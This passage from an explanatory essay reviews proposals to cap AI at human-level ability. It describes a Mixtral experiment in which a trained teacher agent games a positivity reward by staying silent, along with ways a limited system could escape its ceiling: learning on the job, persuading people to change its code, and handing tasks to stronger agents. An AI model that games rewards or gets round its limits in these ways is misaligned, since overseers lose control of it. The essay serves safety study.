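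Real models imitate imperfectly, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral played the student and was also the original model that the teacher had to stay near. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward. With a total KL budget of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student's replies were empty too. The teacher used most of its budget at the start to establish the silence, and staying silent after that added almost no KL divergence.

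With a budget of 10, the teacher did this only some of the time. Even so, Cohen and colleagues doubt that as many as one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real people than from the model imitating them. Another language model compared transcripts and chose the original Mixtral teacher over the budget-20 agent 89% of the time.

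The experiment was small and its result harmless, and silence is not a high-reward strategy for most goals. But the result applies directly to a human-level ceiling. Finetuning a model on average people's work produces an imitation of average people. Reinforcement learning to make that model more useful could then produce behaviour that no average person would show, even while the model stays close to the imitation.

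Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It considers several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three models assign an action 5%, 2% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask a person for help. If an accurate model of the person is among those considered, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the person would, so any limit on a system's divergence from the imitator also holds for its divergence from the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues also accept that staying close to human behaviour may reduce performance.

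### Many copies working fast

A ceiling on a model's ability doesn't limit how much work its copies can do. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of a model as capable as an average worker, each ten times as fast as a person and active all week instead of for 40 hours. Together they do the work of 420,000 people. Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between superintelligence through speed, through the number of cooperating minds, and through quality of thought. A test percentile mainly measures quality of thought. The hardware limits they propose address speed, but their recommendations concern a single system and don't cap the number of copies.

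Many copies of a model together can also solve problems that a single copy usually fails. If a copy has a 2% chance of solving a problem and someone can check the answers, 200 independent attempts find a solution about 98% of the time. Copies of one model aren't fully independent, though, and if they all misunderstand a problem in the same way, more attempts don't help.

A company that hosts its model can limit how many copies run and how fast they run without changing the model's ability, but it can't do so after publishing the weights. Armies and multinational companies control large groups of people, but they rely partly on those people having different interests and reporting one another. Copies of one model might all behave alike, so dividing duties among them would provide less protection than dividing duties among employees.

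### Dangerous skills and average scores

The harm a model could do depends on particular skills, which an average can hide. Setting a separate percentile for each ability would address this, as would Mateusz's separate limits, but only where the dangerous skills can be separated from the useful ones.

Useful and dangerous abilities often don't separate. Mateusz's software engineer should be able to write and test programs but not to insert hidden weaknesses in them. Both tasks require understanding how programs fail, which is probably also why filtering reduced the hacking skill of Moonshot's model so little. Mateusz calls such fields high-risk and says they are common, giving examples that include medical research and psychotherapy. The post cites OpenAI's model o1 as evidence that abilities can separate, because it answered PhD-level questions competently but couldn't play noughts and crosses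 optimally. Gaps like this appear by accident and may close in the next model, so they are weak evidence that a developer could maintain one on purpose.

A model that only matches humans at a dangerous skill may still be unsafe. A middling virologist is not much of a threat, partly because there are few virologists and they work among colleagues who know them. A model with the same expertise would offer it to anyone with an account. To prevent misuse, the ceiling in virology would have to be close to what an average adult knows, which is almost nothing. Experience managing human professionals helps with a model that might misbehave by itself, but much less with one that obeys a malicious user.

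### Learning past the ceiling

A model that learns while it works would improve with experience, as people hired at an average level do. If 1,000 copies each worked for a week and shared what they learned, they would pool about 19 years of experience. A percentile measured before release would soon be out of date, even if nobody deliberately retrained the model to remove its limit.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy would forbid the system to change its own code, and suggest encrypting the code to make changes harder. They argue that an AGI of at most human intelligence couldn't persuade people to change the code for it, because it would lack superhuman manipulation skills. But swindlers with ordinary human skills persuade people to hand over passwords and savings every day. Trazzi and Yampolskiy also concede that preventing self-improvement might be very difficult.

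A developer can freeze the weights, erase the system's notes after each task, and repeat the test regularly. This should work fairly well for a model that answers separate questions. But erasing the notes makes an assistant much less useful on a long project, where it needs to remember what it has already tried.

A limited system could also build or hire a stronger one. According to the wiki page *Mild optimization*, this is a problem for an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough, since handing the task to a more powerful agent is often good enough. A quantilizer is less likely to do this if the people in its base distribution rarely delegate to such agents. This condition becomes harder to meet as more people use AI for their work.

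### Too weak to be useful

A quantilizer limits how often it takes any rare action, good or bad, so the same limit that reduces harm can also rule out the best solutions. Suppose that one in a million human proposals would lead to a cure for a disease, and that the quantilizer can recognize it. With q = 0.1, it would pick that proposal at most once in 100,000 tries. To make it pick the proposal half the time, the developer would have to lower q to two in a million, which raises the bound on expected harm to 500,000 times the human level.

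Trazzi and Yampolskiy admit that a system under all their constraints might not have general intelligence. But much useful work doesn't require rare insight. A company might pay for thousands of average bookkeepers, and a simulated student is useful because it is ordinary. A narrow system can also exceed people in its field without being generally capable. Mateusz gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and poses no threat of takeover.

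These cases exclude some of the work that safety researchers most want from AI. Mateusz leaves out automating alignment research, except for subtasks that people can reliably check, because nobody understands the field well enough to say which limits would be safe. Trazzi and Yampolskiy likewise say their design offers no route to a safe superintelligence. A developer who adopts a ceiling would still have to deal with competitors who don't, and Mateusz writes that the largest AI companies have shown no interest in systems that are safe because they are limited.
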